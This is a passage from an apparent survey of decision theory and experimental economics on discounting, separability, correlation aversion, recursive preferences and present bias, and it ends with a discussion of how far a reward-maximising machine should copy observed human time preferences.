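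The first term depends only on x and the bracketed term only on y, so U is a sum. With more periods, we let y stand for everything after the first period, split off the first period the same way, and repeat with the remaining periods.

This proof is much shorter than Debreu's and does not need a third period or a continuum of outcomes, so it also covers reinforcement learning tasks with only a few possible observations. But additive independence is harder to accept than separability. Someone whose ranking of riskless streams is separable may still care whether they gamble on a whole future at once or on each period separately, even if the odds in each period are the same. Additive independence requires them to be indifferent between the two.

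### Aversion to correlated luck

Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, defined a kind of risk aversion that exists only when outcomes have more than one dimension, such as several periods. Economists now usually call it correlation aversion. A correlation-averse person would rather be sure of exactly one good day out of two than take an even chance of two good days or none, and has the same preference for any other pair of a better and a worse outcome.

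An additive utility rules out this preference. The one-good-day lottery removes the uncertainty about the total but guarantees that one day will be worse than the other. Kochov (2015), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility*, explains that the standard model treats variation over time and variation across chance outcomes symmetrically, so the advantage and the drawback cancel exactly.

Richard compared three families of separable utility functions and found that only one, the negative multiplicative form, has this kind of risk aversion. *A Note on Multivariate Risk and Separable Utility Functions* later extended the results to less regular utility functions. For two days, the negative multiplicative form is

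U(x₁, x₂) = −f₁(x₁)f₂(x₂),

where f₁ and f₂ are positive and get smaller as the outcome improves. Suppose that on either day f is ½ for an outcome of 10 and 1 for an outcome of 0. The one-good-day lottery is then worth −0.5, and the all-or-nothing lottery is worth −(0.25 + 1)/2 = −0.625. Yet if we write each f as e^(−v), the utility becomes −e^(−(v₁ + v₂)), which ranks certain streams exactly as the sum v₁ + v₂ does. So a person can satisfy every one of Debreu's conditions and still be averse to correlated luck.

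Bastianello and Faro (2020), in *Choquet expected utility across time without lotteries*, describe a firm that must choose between solar and carbon technology before an election. The Democrats would pay a subsidy of 10 to firms that chose solar, and the Republicans would pay 10 to firms that chose carbon. If both parties are equally likely to win, the firm may well be indifferent. Now suppose that either subsidy would arrive a year later, and that in the meantime the Republicans would give every firm a tax cut worth 7. A firm that chose solar would get something whoever wins, whereas a firm that chose carbon would get both payments or neither. A cautious manager might now prefer solar, but discounted expected utility still requires indifference.

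Bastianello and Faro trace this requirement to a strong form of stationarity, under which delaying two uncertain streams and inserting the same uncertain income into both doesn't change the preference between them. They proved that this axiom characterizes discounted expected utility in a setting where people form their own probabilities. If the axiom covers only inserted income that rises and falls with everything that follows it, and so offers no hedge, it no longer rules out the manager's caution.

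### A discount that depends on the present

Requiring that today's outcome not influence the ranking of lotteries over the rest of the future limits how far expected utility can depart from a sum. The utility √S, where S is the sum of the daily values, violates this requirement. It ranks a sure value of 4 above an even chance of 10 or 0, because √4 = 2 is more than ½√10, or about 1.58. But if a day worth 16 comes first in either case, the sure option has utility √20, or about 4.47, and the gamble has the higher expected utility of ½√26 + ½√16, or about 4.55.

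To exclude such reversals, we can extend Koopmans's stationarity to lotteries: putting the same outcome in front of two lotteries over futures never changes the preference between them. Richard Meyer in 1976 and Larry Epstein, in *Stationary cardinal utility and optimal growth under uncertainty* (1983), showed how much follows. Together with the expected utility axioms, this condition implies that the utility of a present outcome c followed by a future d is

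U(c, d) = u(c) + b(c)U(d),

where b(c) is positive and may depend on c.

The proof uses the uniqueness of expected utility, meaning that two utilities whose averages rank all lotteries alike can differ only in scale and shift. For a fixed c, the average of U(c, d) ranks lotteries over d when c comes first. By stationarity, the average of U(d) ranks them the same way. So U(c, d) = u(c) + b(c)U(d), where the shift u(c) and the positive scale b(c) may depend on c but not on d.

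Applying the formula again to each remaining future gives

U(c₀, c₁, c₂, …) = u(c₀) + b(c₀)u(c₁) + b(c₀)b(c₁)u(c₂) + ….

This is a sum of rewards with a discount factor, b(c), that depends on the current outcome c. Putting c in front of two streams n times multiplies the difference in their utilities by b(c)ⁿ, so b(c) must be below 1 if changes in the remote future matter less and less. Reinforcement learning theorists later proved closely related theorems for histories of observations and actions.

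When streams are certain, Koopmans's recursive form allows any increasing rule for combining the present with the value of the rest. With lotteries, the rule must be linear in the value of the rest. Kochov explains this by comparing two calculations. In one, we work out the utility of each whole stream and then take the average. In the other, we average the value of the remaining future and then combine it with the present outcome. Stationarity requires the two to agree for every lottery, and with expected utility they agree only if the rule is linear.

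The formula leaves room for correlation aversion. Let u(10) = 1, u(0) = 0, b(10) = 0.8 and b(0) = 0.9, and suppose that every day after the second brings 0. Then

- U(10, 10) = 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8
- U(0, 0) = 0
- U(10, 0) = 1
- U(0, 10) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The all-or-nothing lottery is worth 0.9, and the one-good-day lottery is worth 0.95. A good first day lowers the weight of the second, so a second good day is worth more after a bad one. In general, the one-good-day lottery is better by

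½(b(0) − b(10)) × (U(10, d) − U(0, d)),

where d is the future after the second day. Someone who prefers the better outcome on the second day is therefore correlation averse exactly when better outcomes make them less patient.

The rewards in this formula don't reliably show which outcome is better. Subtracting 20 from the utility of every stream changes no preference, but it changes each reward from u(c) to u(c) − 20(1 − b(c)). In the example, the reward for getting 10 becomes 1 − 4 = −3 and the reward for getting 0 becomes −2, although 10 is still the better outcome. With a constant discount factor, the shift would change every reward by the same amount, so the differences between rewards would stay the same.

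The discount function b, by contrast, is unique. Kochov proved that choices between riskless streams are enough to determine it. So if someone ranks riskless streams by a discounted sum with a constant factor γ, b(c) must equal γ for every c. With an infinite horizon, an additive ranking of riskless streams therefore implies an additive expected utility, provided that stationarity also holds for lotteries. A correlation-averse person has to give up one of these assumptions.

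A preference for the one-good-day lottery does not prove that patience varies. People with a constant discount factor may also prefer to hedge if they do not know the probabilities and judge each option by the worst plausible ones. To separate the two explanations, Kochov considers people who know how much they will receive but not when, such as taxpayers waiting for a refund. If they hedge against uncertainty about the date, no choice of b can explain it.

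### When people learn the outcome

A lottery over streams specifies how likely each stream is, but not when the person finds out which one they will get. In 1978, David Kreps and Evan Porteus described uncertain futures as trees that include this timing. They applied the expected utility axioms separately to the uncertainty that resolves at each date, without assuming that people are indifferent to when it resolves.

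For example, suppose someone will get 9 units of utility tomorrow and, the day after, 16 if a coin lands heads or 0 if it lands tails. The coin can be tossed on either day, and the person cannot use the result to plan. Both timings give the same streams with the same probabilities, so anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected utility of streams must be indifferent between them.

In the form that Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, uses, Kreps and Porteus's value of a future is

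Vₜ = u(cₜ) + βφ⁻¹(E[φ(Vₜ₊₁)]).

Here β is a constant discount factor, E means the average over what the person may learn by the next date, and φ is an increasing function. The expression φ⁻¹(E[φ(Vₜ₊₁)]) is a certainty equivalent, the sure value that is as good as the uncertain one. Suppose φ(x) = √x and β = 1. If the toss is tomorrow, the person will then face a total of 25 or 9. The average of the square roots is (5 + 3)/2 = 4, so the prospect is worth 4² = 16. If the toss is a day later, the uncertain part is worth (½√16)² = 4, and adding the 9 gives 13. The person would give up to 3 units of utility today to have the coin tossed a day earlier. If φ is a straight line, both arrangements are worth 17.

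In *Once Upon a Time Preference*, Traeger (2012) argues that a rational decision maker should not pay for useless information. But the Kreps–Porteus framework cannot combine nonlinear attitudes to risk at each date with general indifference to when uncertainty is resolved. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) states that, if past outcomes do not affect preferences, Kreps–Porteus preferences are indifferent to this timing only when they reduce to expected utility.

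### Separating risk from time

Additive discounted utility also uses a single function u to represent attitudes to both risk and uneven consumption over time. Suppose u(c) = √c and γ = ½. Receiving 25 today and 100 on every later day is worth 5 + 10 = 15, the same as receiving 56.25 every day. Now suppose a coin toss decides between 25 every day, worth 10, and 100 every day, worth 20. The toss is worth 15 on average, so it is also as good as 56.25 every day. If u were more sharply curved, the constant daily amount equivalent to each option would be lower. Someone who dislikes gambling more must therefore also be less willing to accept uneven consumption over time.

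Economists measure willingness to shift consumption over time by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of later to present consumption rises when later consumption becomes 1% cheaper relative to present consumption. For u(c) = c^ρ/ρ, this elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), and relative risk aversion, the usual measure of dislike for proportional risks, is 1 − ρ, so their product is always 1. No axiom of expected utility requires this relationship, and Traeger cites evidence that people are more risk averse than it allows.

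Rossman and Selden found that staying within expected utility and choosing a different h for the attitude to risk can have strange results. They took standard preferences over certain amounts for two periods, and assumed that a person who gets 10,000 in the first period has a relative risk aversion of 2 toward the second. These assumptions fix h over a range of streams. If the first-period amount rises by 10%, to 11,000, the implied risk aversion at a second-period amount of 22,400 is −4.76, which means the person seeks risk.

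Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, separated the two attitudes by giving up expected utility over whole streams. Their formula, with neither α nor ρ equal to zero, is

Uₜ = [(1 − β)cₜ^ρ + βMₜ^ρ]^(1/ρ), with Mₜ = (E[Uₜ₊₁^α])^(1/α).

We use α to reduce the uncertain future to its certainty equivalent M, then use ρ to combine M with present consumption. Relative risk aversion is now 1 − α, and the elasticity of substitution is still 1/(1 − ρ). With this scaling, a constant stream of c has value c.

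Let ρ = ½ and β = ½. Receiving 25 today and 100 on every later day is worth (½ × 5 + ½ × 10)² = 56.25, as before. If α is also ½, a coin toss that gives either 25 or 100 every day from tomorrow has a certainty equivalent of 56.25 too. Changing α to −1 lowers the certainty equivalent to 1/(½ × 0.04 + ½ × 0.01) = 40, but the first stream is still worth 56.25 because it involves no risk.

When α = ρ, raising both sides of the formula to the power ρ gives an ordinary discounted sum. Otherwise, *Dynamic Programming* (2024) notes, the value of a whole lifetime has no neat formula, and researchers have to work with the recursion directly. Economists have nonetheless used these preferences widely, including in research on asset prices, climate policy and pensions.

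Epstein–Zin preferences are a special case of Kreps and Porteus's, so they also involve a preference about when to learn outcomes. When α is less than ρ, people prefer to learn them early. The earlier coin example, with φ(x) = √x, is the case α = ρ/2.

This preference for early information works against correlation aversion. Stanca compares a single coin toss that sets consumption at 1 or 0 for all future dates with a separate toss for each date. The single toss offers no hedge, but it reveals everything at once. With two dates, u(c) = c and the same φ and β as before, the single toss is worth (½√2)² = 0.5. With separate tosses, the value after the first toss is either 1.25 or 0.25, so the prospect is worth (½√1.25 + ½√0.25)², or about 0.65. Hedging therefore matters more than early information in this example, and Stanca proved that this is always true for Epstein–Zin preferences with α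 below ρ.

Correlation aversion can also change policy recommendations. Stanca adapts a model of income tax and education in which children partly inherit ability. With additive utility, the best rate of tax progressivity is 33% when differences in innate ability do not persist between generations, and 35% when they persist strongly. With correlation-averse preferences, the rates are about 45% and 52%, because persistent inequality then matters in itself.

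### The costs of giving up additivity

Epstein–Zin preferences separate risk aversion from substitution over time, but not from the taste for early information, because lowering α strengthens both risk aversion and that taste. This matters in a well-known model of stock returns, in which consumption growth has a small persistent component. Stanca calculates that, with the usual parameters, an investor with relative risk aversion of 7.5 would give up 30% of their wealth to remove that persistence, and an investor with relative risk aversion of 10 would give up 40%. Stanca considers these figures unreasonably high and proposes a more general φ that partly separates the two attitudes.

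The preferences can also violate monotonicity, which requires the person to choose an option if it leads to a better stream however chance turns out. Take φ(x) = √x and β = 1 again, so that the person ranks certain streams by their total utility. The first option gives 10 today, then 16 tomorrow if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The second gives nothing today, then 25 tomorrow for heads and 9 for tails. The first option has the higher total either way, 26 against 25 for heads and 10 against 9 for tails. But its value is 10 + (½√16 + ½√0)² = 14, while the second's is (½√25 + ½√9)² = 16, so the person chooses the second option even though they would rank its stream lower whichever way the coin landed.

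In *On Monotone Recursive Preferences* (2017), Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand identified which recursive preferences avoid such choices. Preferences of the Meyer–Epstein form and the risk-sensitive preferences that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced in 1995 avoid them, but several Epstein–Zin models do not. Bommier and Le Grand had already found, in *A Robust Approach to Risk Aversion* (2014), that the first two families are the only Kreps–Porteus preferences that are both stationary and monotone.

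Risk-sensitive preferences use φ(x) = −e^(−x/θ), where a smaller positive θ means more aversion to risk. With this φ, adding a fixed amount to every possible value raises the certainty equivalent by that amount. A sure gain therefore has the same effect whether it comes as part of the gamble or separately, so the reversal in the coin example cannot occur.

But a person with these preferences who discounts the future still prefers to learn outcomes early. Suppose θ = 1, β = ½ and an uncertain future is worth 2 or 0 with equal chances. If the person learns the outcome a period later, they reduce the gamble to its certainty equivalent of about 0.57, then halve that to 0.28. If they learn it now, they face an immediate gamble between discounted values of 1 and 0, which has a certainty equivalent of about 0.38. Learning early is better because halving the stakes more than halves the penalty for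 risk. The difference disappears only when β is 1.

Traeger turned this into a general argument against discounting. Traeger proved that a person's discount factor must be 1 if they rank certain streams by a sum of utilities, are averse to risk beyond their dislike of uneven consumption, have a ranking of lotteries that does not change with the date, and will not pay for useless information. Such a person ranks lotteries by the average of −e^(−(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T)/θ), which is Richard's negative multiplicative form. They still give less weight to the distant future if it is more uncertain, because a wider spread of possible totals lowers the certainty equivalent. Traeger assumes a finite planning horizon. Over an endless future, an undiscounted total may be infinite, and the formula may then not distinguish one stream from another.

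## Tests of stationarity, from 1981: do people discount at a constant rate?

In Koopmans's theorem, stationarity keeps the discount factor constant. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people satisfy it, mostly by having them choose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. Many people are especially impatient when the smaller payment is available immediately. But satisfying stationarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping to one's plans.

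### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Suppose an experimenter asks someone three questions:

- Question A, asked today: would you rather have $100 today or $105 in a week?
- Question B, asked today: would you rather have $100 in four weeks or $105 in five weeks?
- Question C, asked four weeks from now: would you rather have $100 today or $105 in a week?

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, defines three conditions that such questions can test. Stationarity requires the same answer to A and B, which are both asked today and offer the larger payment a week after the smaller one. Time invariance requires the same answer to A and C, so that the choice does not depend on the calendar date. Time consistency requires the same answer to B and C, which offer the same payments on the same dates.

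Any two of these conditions imply the third. For example, if A matches B and A matches C, then B matches C. So if someone violates one condition, they must violate at least one other. Economists who find that A and B differ often conclude that the person will be time inconsistent, but this follows only if the person is time invariant.

### Why only constant discounting keeps plans consistent

Economists had studied time consistency long before these experiments. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered someone who divides a fixed stock of consumption over time and can revise the plan later. At time τ, this person values a plan C at

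∫ λ(t − τ) u(C(t), t) dt.

The weight λ depends on the delay between now and the date of consumption. The utility u can also depend on the date itself, since champagne may be worth more on a birthday.

Suppose it is 1956 and the person is dividing consumption between 1957 and 1958. These years are one and two years away, so the weight of 1958 relative to 1957 is λ(2)/λ(1). A year later it is λ(1)/λ(0). If the two ratios differ, the person will want to change the division. With λ(0) = 1, consistency therefore requires λ(2) = λ(1)². Comparing 1958 with 1959 in the same way gives λ(3) = λ(1)³, and so on, so the weights must be λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k. Conversely, when the weights have this form, each passing year multiplies all the remaining weights by 1/k, so the best plan stays the same.

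This result restricts only the weights that depend on delay. Weights that depend on the calendar date can follow any pattern, because they do not change as the date approaches. Someone might prefer one glass of champagne on their birthday to two the day after, but prefer two glasses on the second of the next month to one on the first. These preferences violate stationarity, but the person will still agree with the plan when the birthday comes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues from such cases that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none.

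People who expect to abandon their plans can try to prevent it. Strotz chose to have a nine-month salary paid over twelve months, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. People who can't bind themselves this way can choose the best plan among those they will follow. Strotz used the term "spendthrifts" for people who do neither.

### Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting

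Strotz suspected that most people are born with a tendency to overvalue immediate satisfactions and learn to plan consistently. Two formulas are now common for this tendency. Hyperbolic discounting gives an outcome t days away the weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson made popular in 1997, gives today a weight of 1 and the following days weights of

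βδ, βδ², βδ³, ….

The factor δ works like an ordinary discount factor, while β applies once to everything that is not immediate. A β below 1 is called present bias.

For money, keep δ = 0.99 from the earlier apple example, but raise β from 0.4 to 0.7 and let u(x) = x. The person takes 100 today, because 110 tomorrow is worth only 110 × 0.7 × 0.99 = 76.2. If both payments are delayed by 100 days, the 100 is worth 100 × 0.7 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 25.6 and the 110 is worth 110 × 0.7 × 0.99¹⁰¹ = 27.9, so the person plans to wait for the 110.

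No constant discount factor γ fits both choices. Taking 100 today requires u(100) > γu(110). Waiting on day 100 requires γ¹⁰⁰u(100) < γ¹⁰¹u(110), and dividing by γ¹⁰⁰ gives u(100) < γu(110). These conditions contradict each other for any u.

Hyperbolic discounting gives the same reversal, but earlier. With k = 0.2, the person is indifferent when the 100 is five days away, because both payments are then worth 50. They prefer to wait when the 100 is further away than that, and prefer the 100 when it is closer. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter changes their mind only when the 100 becomes available.

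Animals also switch to a smaller, sooner reward as both rewards get closer, according to *Cardinal Anomalies* (2015). People did not switch for small sums paid during a single session, but they did for relief from a loud noise and for money paid over weeks or years.

### Thaler's questions and their sequel in 61 countries

In 1981, Richard Thaler asked small groups of students to imagine they had won money in a lottery and to say how much they would need to be paid later to be willing to wait. For a $15 prize, the median answers in one group were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. If utility is proportional to money, these answers imply continuously compounded annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%.

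Later studies show a similar pattern. *Exponential discounting anomalies* reports that Frederick and colleagues plotted discount factors from published studies against the length of the delay. The factors were higher for longer delays, but this relationship disappeared when the researchers left out studies with horizons of a year or less. The extra impatience therefore seems to be concentrated in the near future.

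The answers Thaler collected do not test stationarity directly. All the delays began immediately and differed only in length, whereas a direct test requires comparing equal delays that begin at different times. People might discount more per year over short intervals, whenever those intervals start. The amounts also differed, so an unusual enough utility function could fit all three answers with a constant discount factor.

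Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, tested for several of these patterns separately. They asked 13,629 people in 61 countries about imaginary sums, which they scaled to local incomes. In the United States, the first choice was between $500 now and $550 in a year. Three of the patterns were:

- Present bias: choosing $500 now over $550 in a year, but $550 in two years over $500 in one year.
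- Magnitude effect: choosing $500 now over $550 in a year, but $5,500 in a year over $5,000 now.
- Sign effect: choosing to receive $500 now rather than $550 in a year, but also to pay $500 now rather than $550 in a year.

In the study, 54% of participants showed at least one of the five patterns. The sign effect was the most common, at 40.1%, and 13.8% showed the magnitude effect. The share with present bias was between these two. About 11% discounted more over two separate years than over the same two years as a whole, so interval length probably explains some of the pattern in Thaler's answers. Differences between countries accounted for at most 8% of the variation in any of the five patterns.

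These figures do not measure how many people discount at a constant rate. Someone who always takes the earlier payment shows no reversal, even if they would with other amounts. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that this is why people in worse financial circumstances may appear more consistent. The choices were also hypothetical, although the researchers cite evidence that such choices resemble real ones.

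Thaler had already found both the magnitude effect and the sign effect. One group was indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, and between $3,000 now and $4,000 in a year. Students who imagined paying fines had much lower discount rates than those who imagined winning prizes.

For single payments, neither effect conflicts with stationarity. Let γ = 0.95 per year, and suppose the utilities of receiving $500, $550, $5,000 and $5,500 are 1, 1.05, 5 and 5.4. A person then prefers $500 now to $550 in a year, because 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.998 is less than 1, but prefers $5,500 in a year to $5,000 now, because 0.95 × 5.4 = 5.13 is more than 5. If paying $500 and $550 have utilities −1 and −1.1, the person prefers to pay $500 now rather than $550 in a year, because 0.95 × (−1.1) = −1.045 is less than −1. A sum of rewards with a constant discount factor can therefore produce both effects, provided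 the rewards are not proportional to money.

### All three conditions in the same people

Halevy tested all three conditions on first-year students at the University of British Columbia. The students attended weekly economics tutorials, so collecting a later payment required no extra trip. For each of questions A, B and C, they completed a list of choices between $100 and a payment a week later that ranged from $99 to $110. Their choices showed how much each student needed in order to wait. Other lists used stakes of about $10.

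In the main experiment, students knew they would choose again in week four, and a coin toss determined whether the earlier or the later choice counted. Students might have repeated their earlier answer to avoid the risk from the coin toss. To check this, Halevy ran a second experiment in which students did not know what the later session would involve, and only the choices in that session determined its payments. The results for the $100 lists were similar.

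| Conditions satisfied | Main experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | 37% |
| Stationarity only | 21% | 20% |
| Time invariance only | 10% | 10% |
| Time consistency only | 13% | 5% |
| None | 21% | 27% |

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting predicts that people satisfy only time invariance. Twelve students in the main experiment fit this pattern, but only three of them were more impatient when the smaller payment was immediate. Of the 61 students who were time inconsistent, 25 had stationary preferences, so questions asked on a single day would not have revealed their inconsistency. If answers that differ by only $1 count as the same, about 60% of the students in the main experiment were time consistent.

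On average, students in the main experiment needed $103.68 to wait a week instead of taking $100 today. They needed $104.21 to wait from week four to week five when asked in advance, and $104.92 when asked in week four. Only the difference between $103.68 and $104.92 was statistically clear, so the average answers showed a violation of time invariance but not of stationarity. The students also showed a magnitude effect, since they needed a larger premium, about 6%, to wait a week when the amount was $10.

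These results make it risky to infer from choices made on one day that people break their plans. However, the results come from one group of students, with one-week delays and only monetary rewards.

### Effort, food and money

*Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) studied choices about work instead of money, because people can choose when to spend money but have to do work at a particular time. Over seven weeks, 102 participants in Berkeley did tedious tasks, transcribing blurry Greek letters and completing rows of Tetris, and received $100 at the end if they finished everything. In week one, they divided the tasks between weeks two and three, with each task in week two replacing between half a task and one and a half tasks in week three. In week two, they divided the tasks again, and a random draw determined which decision they had to carry out.

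The 80 people in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week two when they planned ahead. When week two came, they assigned 24.1, about 9% fewer. The estimated β was 0.89 for work and 0.97 for money, or 0.99 for money when estimated from three-week delays alone. Among people who completed both parts, 56% were present biased about work and 33% about money, and a person's β for work had almost no correlation with their β for money. The journal version, *Working over Time* (2015), reports the same overall pattern.

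Halevy objects that participants made their first decisions in a laboratory and later ones online, so the change of setting may have affected the results. Halevy also argues that carrying out only a random selection of the decisions could have caused inconsistency. Reddinger (2025) tested this kind of randomness with workers who divided 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far more present bias when the decision was certain to be carried out. Experiments that use random selection may therefore underestimate present bias.

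Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies. They estimate β for money at 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting. For other rewards the estimate is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). A β of 0.75 means that putting off a treat until tomorrow takes away a quarter of its value, on top of ordinary discounting. Present bias was weakest for money, stronger for effort and strongest for consumption.

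*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (2021) covers 220 estimates from 28 articles whose participants divided rewards between dates, as in the Berkeley study. People were present biased on average, but correcting for selective reporting reduced the difference between money and other rewards. *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2020) found strong present bias for both money and food among 697 low-income Chinese high school students. The students' choices about money predicted their behavior outside the experiment better than their choices about food did.

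On average, people do not discount at a constant rate, especially when the reward is something they consume. But individuals differ greatly, and a preference reversal can have several causes.

### Should a machine copy these choices?

One possible cause is an unknown risk that the later payment will fail. Suppose someone does not discount at all, but thinks a payer is equally likely to be perfectly reliable or to have a 50% chance of disappearing each day. A payment due tomorrow then has a 75% chance of arriving, so 110 tomorrow is worth 82.5 and the person takes 100 today. Payments due in 100 and 101 days each have almost exactly a 50% chance of arriving, so the person prefers the later 110, worth 55, to the earlier 100, worth 50. If the payer is still there on day 100, the person will be nearly certain that it is reliable and will still choose to wait.

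This person violates stationarity and time invariance but is time consistent. In 1998, Peter Sozou showed that a similar calculation can produce the hyperbolic formula exactly. If the failure rate is constant but unknown, and the person's beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance that a payment survives for t days is 1/(1 + kt).

Augenblick and colleagues cite an experiment by James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger that also suggests risk affects patience. People favored the sooner payment when it was certain and the later one had an 80% chance of being paid. They were more patient when the chances were 50% and 40%, although the later payment was still 80% as likely as the sooner one.

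A machine should represent this risk as a probability in its model of the environment and update it as evidence comes in, rather than have the risk copied into its reward. If the reward also contained a hyperbolic discount, the machine would count the risk twice, and would keep discounting after it learned that the payer was reliable. But risk cannot explain every reversal, because people with accurate beliefs who were reacting only to risk would have no reason to change their plans without new information.

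Using money as the reward may also distort the results. If someone can borrow and save at 5%, they should take whichever payment is worth more at that rate, then borrow or save to spend when they like. Their choice reflects the interest rate rather than their impatience. Someone else may take the money now because they need it for rent. In Halevy's main experiment, 25 students chose every immediate payment on at least one of the $100 lists for questions A and C, and only four of them were time invariant.

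A machine that copied such choices would represent a temporary shortage of cash as a lasting preference about time. The designer could avoid this by asking people about the outcomes they want money for, or by including their cash and debts in the machine's observations. But a shortage of cash can't fully explain present bias, because the bias is stronger for rewards other than money.

A third possibility is that people lose self-control and act against what they want, in which case a machine should follow the plan they made in advance. In week four of the Berkeley study, participants could make their advance plan more likely to count than their later choice. When this was free, 59% did so, and they tended to be the people who had shown present bias. This evidence is limited, because participants would not pay for the commitment. Strotz explained such reluctance by arguing that people value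 the freedom to change their minds because they do not know what they will want or what opportunities they will have.

Finally, people may truly care more about the present, whenever that is. Strotz compared a person over time to a series of different individuals with conflicting interests. In that case, a machine has no single ranking to copy. If it applied β = 0.7 afresh each day, it would have the same conflict, planning to wait for 110 and then taking 100.

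The designer could instead fix the weights on the day the machine receives its goal. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99, the discount factor would be 0.693 for the first day and 0.99 for every later day. Because these weights are tied to calendar dates, the machine would be time consistent, and its goal would still be a sum of rewards. But the machine would need to observe the date, and it would permanently favor the day it happened to start.

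Strotz suggested trusting people's judgments about their own future, as long as those judgments did not involve the next couple of years. When every option is in the future, β multiplies all of them equally and does not affect their ranking. A machine that learned from such choices would discount by the constant factor δ alone, but it would also favor a person's earlier plans over their later choices. If a later choice is a true preference rather than a lapse, the designer needs a further reason to overrule it.

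## Tests of separability, from 1991: does the order and shape of a sequence matter?

A person whose discount rate changes over time can still value a future by adding up its parts if their preferences are separable. To test separability, researchers asked people to compare whole sequences instead of single payments. They found that people often prefer sequences that improve over time, which is consistent with adding up the parts. But people also often prefer to spread good events out, and a sum can't represent that preference.

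### Rising wages and postponed dinners

Suppose two jobs are identical except that one salary rises gradually from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years, while the other falls from $27,000 to $23,000. Loewenstein and Sicherman offered people this choice in *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?* (1991), and 83% preferred the rising salary, according to *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 2008). If the salaries change by $1,000 a year and the interest rate is 5%, the falling salary is worth about $890 more, because the worker can save the extra early pay and spend it later with interest. *Negative Time Preference* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1991) notes that explaining this advantage had little effect on people's preferences.

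These preferences break impatience but not separability. If utility is proportional to pay and year t has weight wₜ, someone who prefers the rising salary must have

4w₅ + 2w₄ > 4w₁ + 2w₂.

Weights that grow by 10% a year are consistent with separability and stationarity when the future has a fixed length, because Fishburn's theorem then allows a discount factor above 1. However, *Preference for increasing wages* (2013) reports four studies in which people favored rising payments more strongly when the payments were larger. This doesn't fit a weighted sum of dollar amounts, because multiplying every payment by ten would not change how the sum ranks the sequences.

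The preference for improvement also depends on how people picture the choice. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked 95 Harvard students about free dinners. Of the 82 who preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they had to schedule both dinners, 57% put the Greek one first. At least 37% must therefore have wanted the French dinner sooner when it was the only one, but put it second when scheduling both.

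Let F be the French dinner, G the Greek one and H an ordinary dinner at home. If the same utility function u applies in both months, with weights w₁ and w₂, the two answers require

w₁u(F) + w₂u(H) > w₁u(H) + w₂u(F), so w₁ > w₂,

w₁u(G) + w₂u(F) > w₁u(F) + w₂u(G), so w₂ > w₁.

The same pattern appeared when dinner at home replaced the Greek dinner. In that version, the two questions describe nearly the same futures, since most people eat at home on most nights. Someone who answers them differently has no stable ranking of futures, so there is nothing for a formula to represent, whether additive or not.

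In another question, 48 museum visitors chose the order of two weekend visits, one with an irritating aunt and one with friends. When the weekends were this one and the next, 90% put the aunt first, and 83% did so for two neighboring weekends about six months away. But when one visit was this weekend and the other was 26 weeks later, only 52% put her first. So at least ten visitors put her first in both neighboring pairs but last when the visits were 26 weeks apart. If they would put her first in any two neighboring weekends, their weights must satisfy w₀ < w₁ < … < w₂₆, but postponing her visit for 26 weeks requires w₀ > w₂₆.

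Frederick and Loewenstein found that the preference for improvement can disappear when people state prices instead of choosing. In one study, 181 students considered job offers from two laboratories. One offered $2,000 now and $1,000 in a year. The other offered $1,000 now, and the students said how much it would have to pay in a year to be equally attractive. Anyone who valued improvement for its own sake should have asked for less than $2,000, but only four did, and the average answer was $2,711. In another study, 73% of students preferred to do three unpleasant tasks in order from worst to mildest. But when other students stated the pay they would need for each of two orders, 65% gave the same amount.

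The difference was even larger for eating three ounces of ketchup. When people chose a date, 81% wanted to eat it that day. When they priced each date, only 14% asked for less money to eat it that day than to eat it later. Setting a price may remind people of interest and the benefits of postponing costs, while choosing a date may make them think of dread. So preferring improvement when asked one kind of question is weak evidence that a person prefers it in general.

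### A shared dinner that changes the choice

To test separability itself, researchers must change something that two sequences share and see whether the preference between them changes. Loewenstein and Prelec describe such a test, in which 37 Yale students chose between A and B and then between C and D.

| Option | Weekend 1 | Weekend 2 | Weekend 3 | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | French | Home | Home | 16% |
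| B | Home | French | Home | 84% |
| C | French | Home | Lobster | 54% |
| D | Home | French | Lobster | 46% |

C and D are the same as A and B except for a lobster dinner on the last weekend. At least 38% of the students must have chosen both B and C. For any period utilities v₁ and v₂, these choices require

v₁(H) + v₂(F) > v₁(F) + v₂(H),

v₁(F) + v₂(H) > v₁(H) + v₂(F).

The inequalities contradict each other whatever the weights or discount factors, because v₁ and v₂ can be any functions. Diminishing utility within a weekend can't explain the reversal either, since no option has more than one fancy dinner in a weekend. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that people like B and C because these options spread the good dinners more evenly over the three weeks.

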